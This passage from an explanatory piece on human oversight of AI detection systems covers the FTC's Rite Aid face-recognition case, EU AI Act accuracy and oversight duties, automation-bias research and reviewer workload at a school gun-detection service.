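The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described the consequences of poor records in its 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of theft or other misconduct. When the software reported a match, it alerted employees on their phones. According to the FTC's complaint, false matches led employees to follow customers, search them, accuse them in front of others or call the police. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

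The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, had added low-quality pictures to its list, had trained employees poorly and had not tracked false matches. In one five-day period, the system reported the same person more than 900 times in over 130 shops across the country. Nobody could have visited them all, so a simple count of alerts per person would have revealed the problem. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement that banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

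A useful record contains the image, the score, each reviewer's decision, the time of every message and whether the detection turned out to be correct. An operator can use it to calculate precision for each camera and range of scores, and to find objects that repeatedly cause false alarms. Images of those objects can serve as hard negatives. The record should also include real objects that the system missed, because otherwise a higher threshold will always look like an improvement.

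### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a "high-risk" system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. If the system identifies people at a distance, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

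Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions. High-risk systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their output. The article mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail, which would include the altered picture of the skiers. It requires measures "where appropriate" and does not set a maximum attack success rate. Developers must therefore decide how much protection is enough, at least until technical standards are more specific.

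These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

The list includes identifying people by their faces at a distance, but not ordinary photo labelling. A gun detector in a school is harder to classify. It does not identify anyone, but the list also includes systems used to dispatch emergency services, which might cover a detector that alerts the police directly.

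### Do reviewers catch the errors?

A common objection to human review is that people tend to agree with the machine. Article 14 calls this automation bias and requires developers to help reviewers stay aware of it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each radiologist read 50 breast X-rays alongside suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

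Reviewers can also get used to seeing nothing important. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Real guns are even rarer in Baltimore County, where, by the inspector general's figures, fewer than one in 2,500 of the objects that Omnilert's reviewers see requires the police.

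A score of 90% encourages a reviewer to see a gun, but months of false alarms from umbrellas and phones make the same reviewer more likely to dismiss one. Omnilert's reviewers do not approve everything, since the monitoring service filters out 96% of the flagged objects. But nobody outside the company knows how many of the rejected objects are real guns.

Reviewers may also have a heavy workload. Omnilert's system runs in more than 600 schools, including 165 in Baltimore County. If the other schools produce flags at the rate estimated for Baltimore County, Omnilert's reviewers see about 1,100 a day, or one every 80 seconds on average. Most flags probably arrive during school hours, when the interval would be much shorter.

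An operator can reduce automation bias by hiding the score until the reviewer has decided. A second reviewer also helps, if they do not know what the first one decided. To keep reviewers alert, the operator can borrow a method from airport security, where X-ray machines insert artificial images of weapons into pictures of real bags. A monitoring centre could mix in pictures of real guns and of harmless objects such as clarinets, and count how often its reviewers get each kind wrong. It would have to ensure that these test images could never reach a school or the police.
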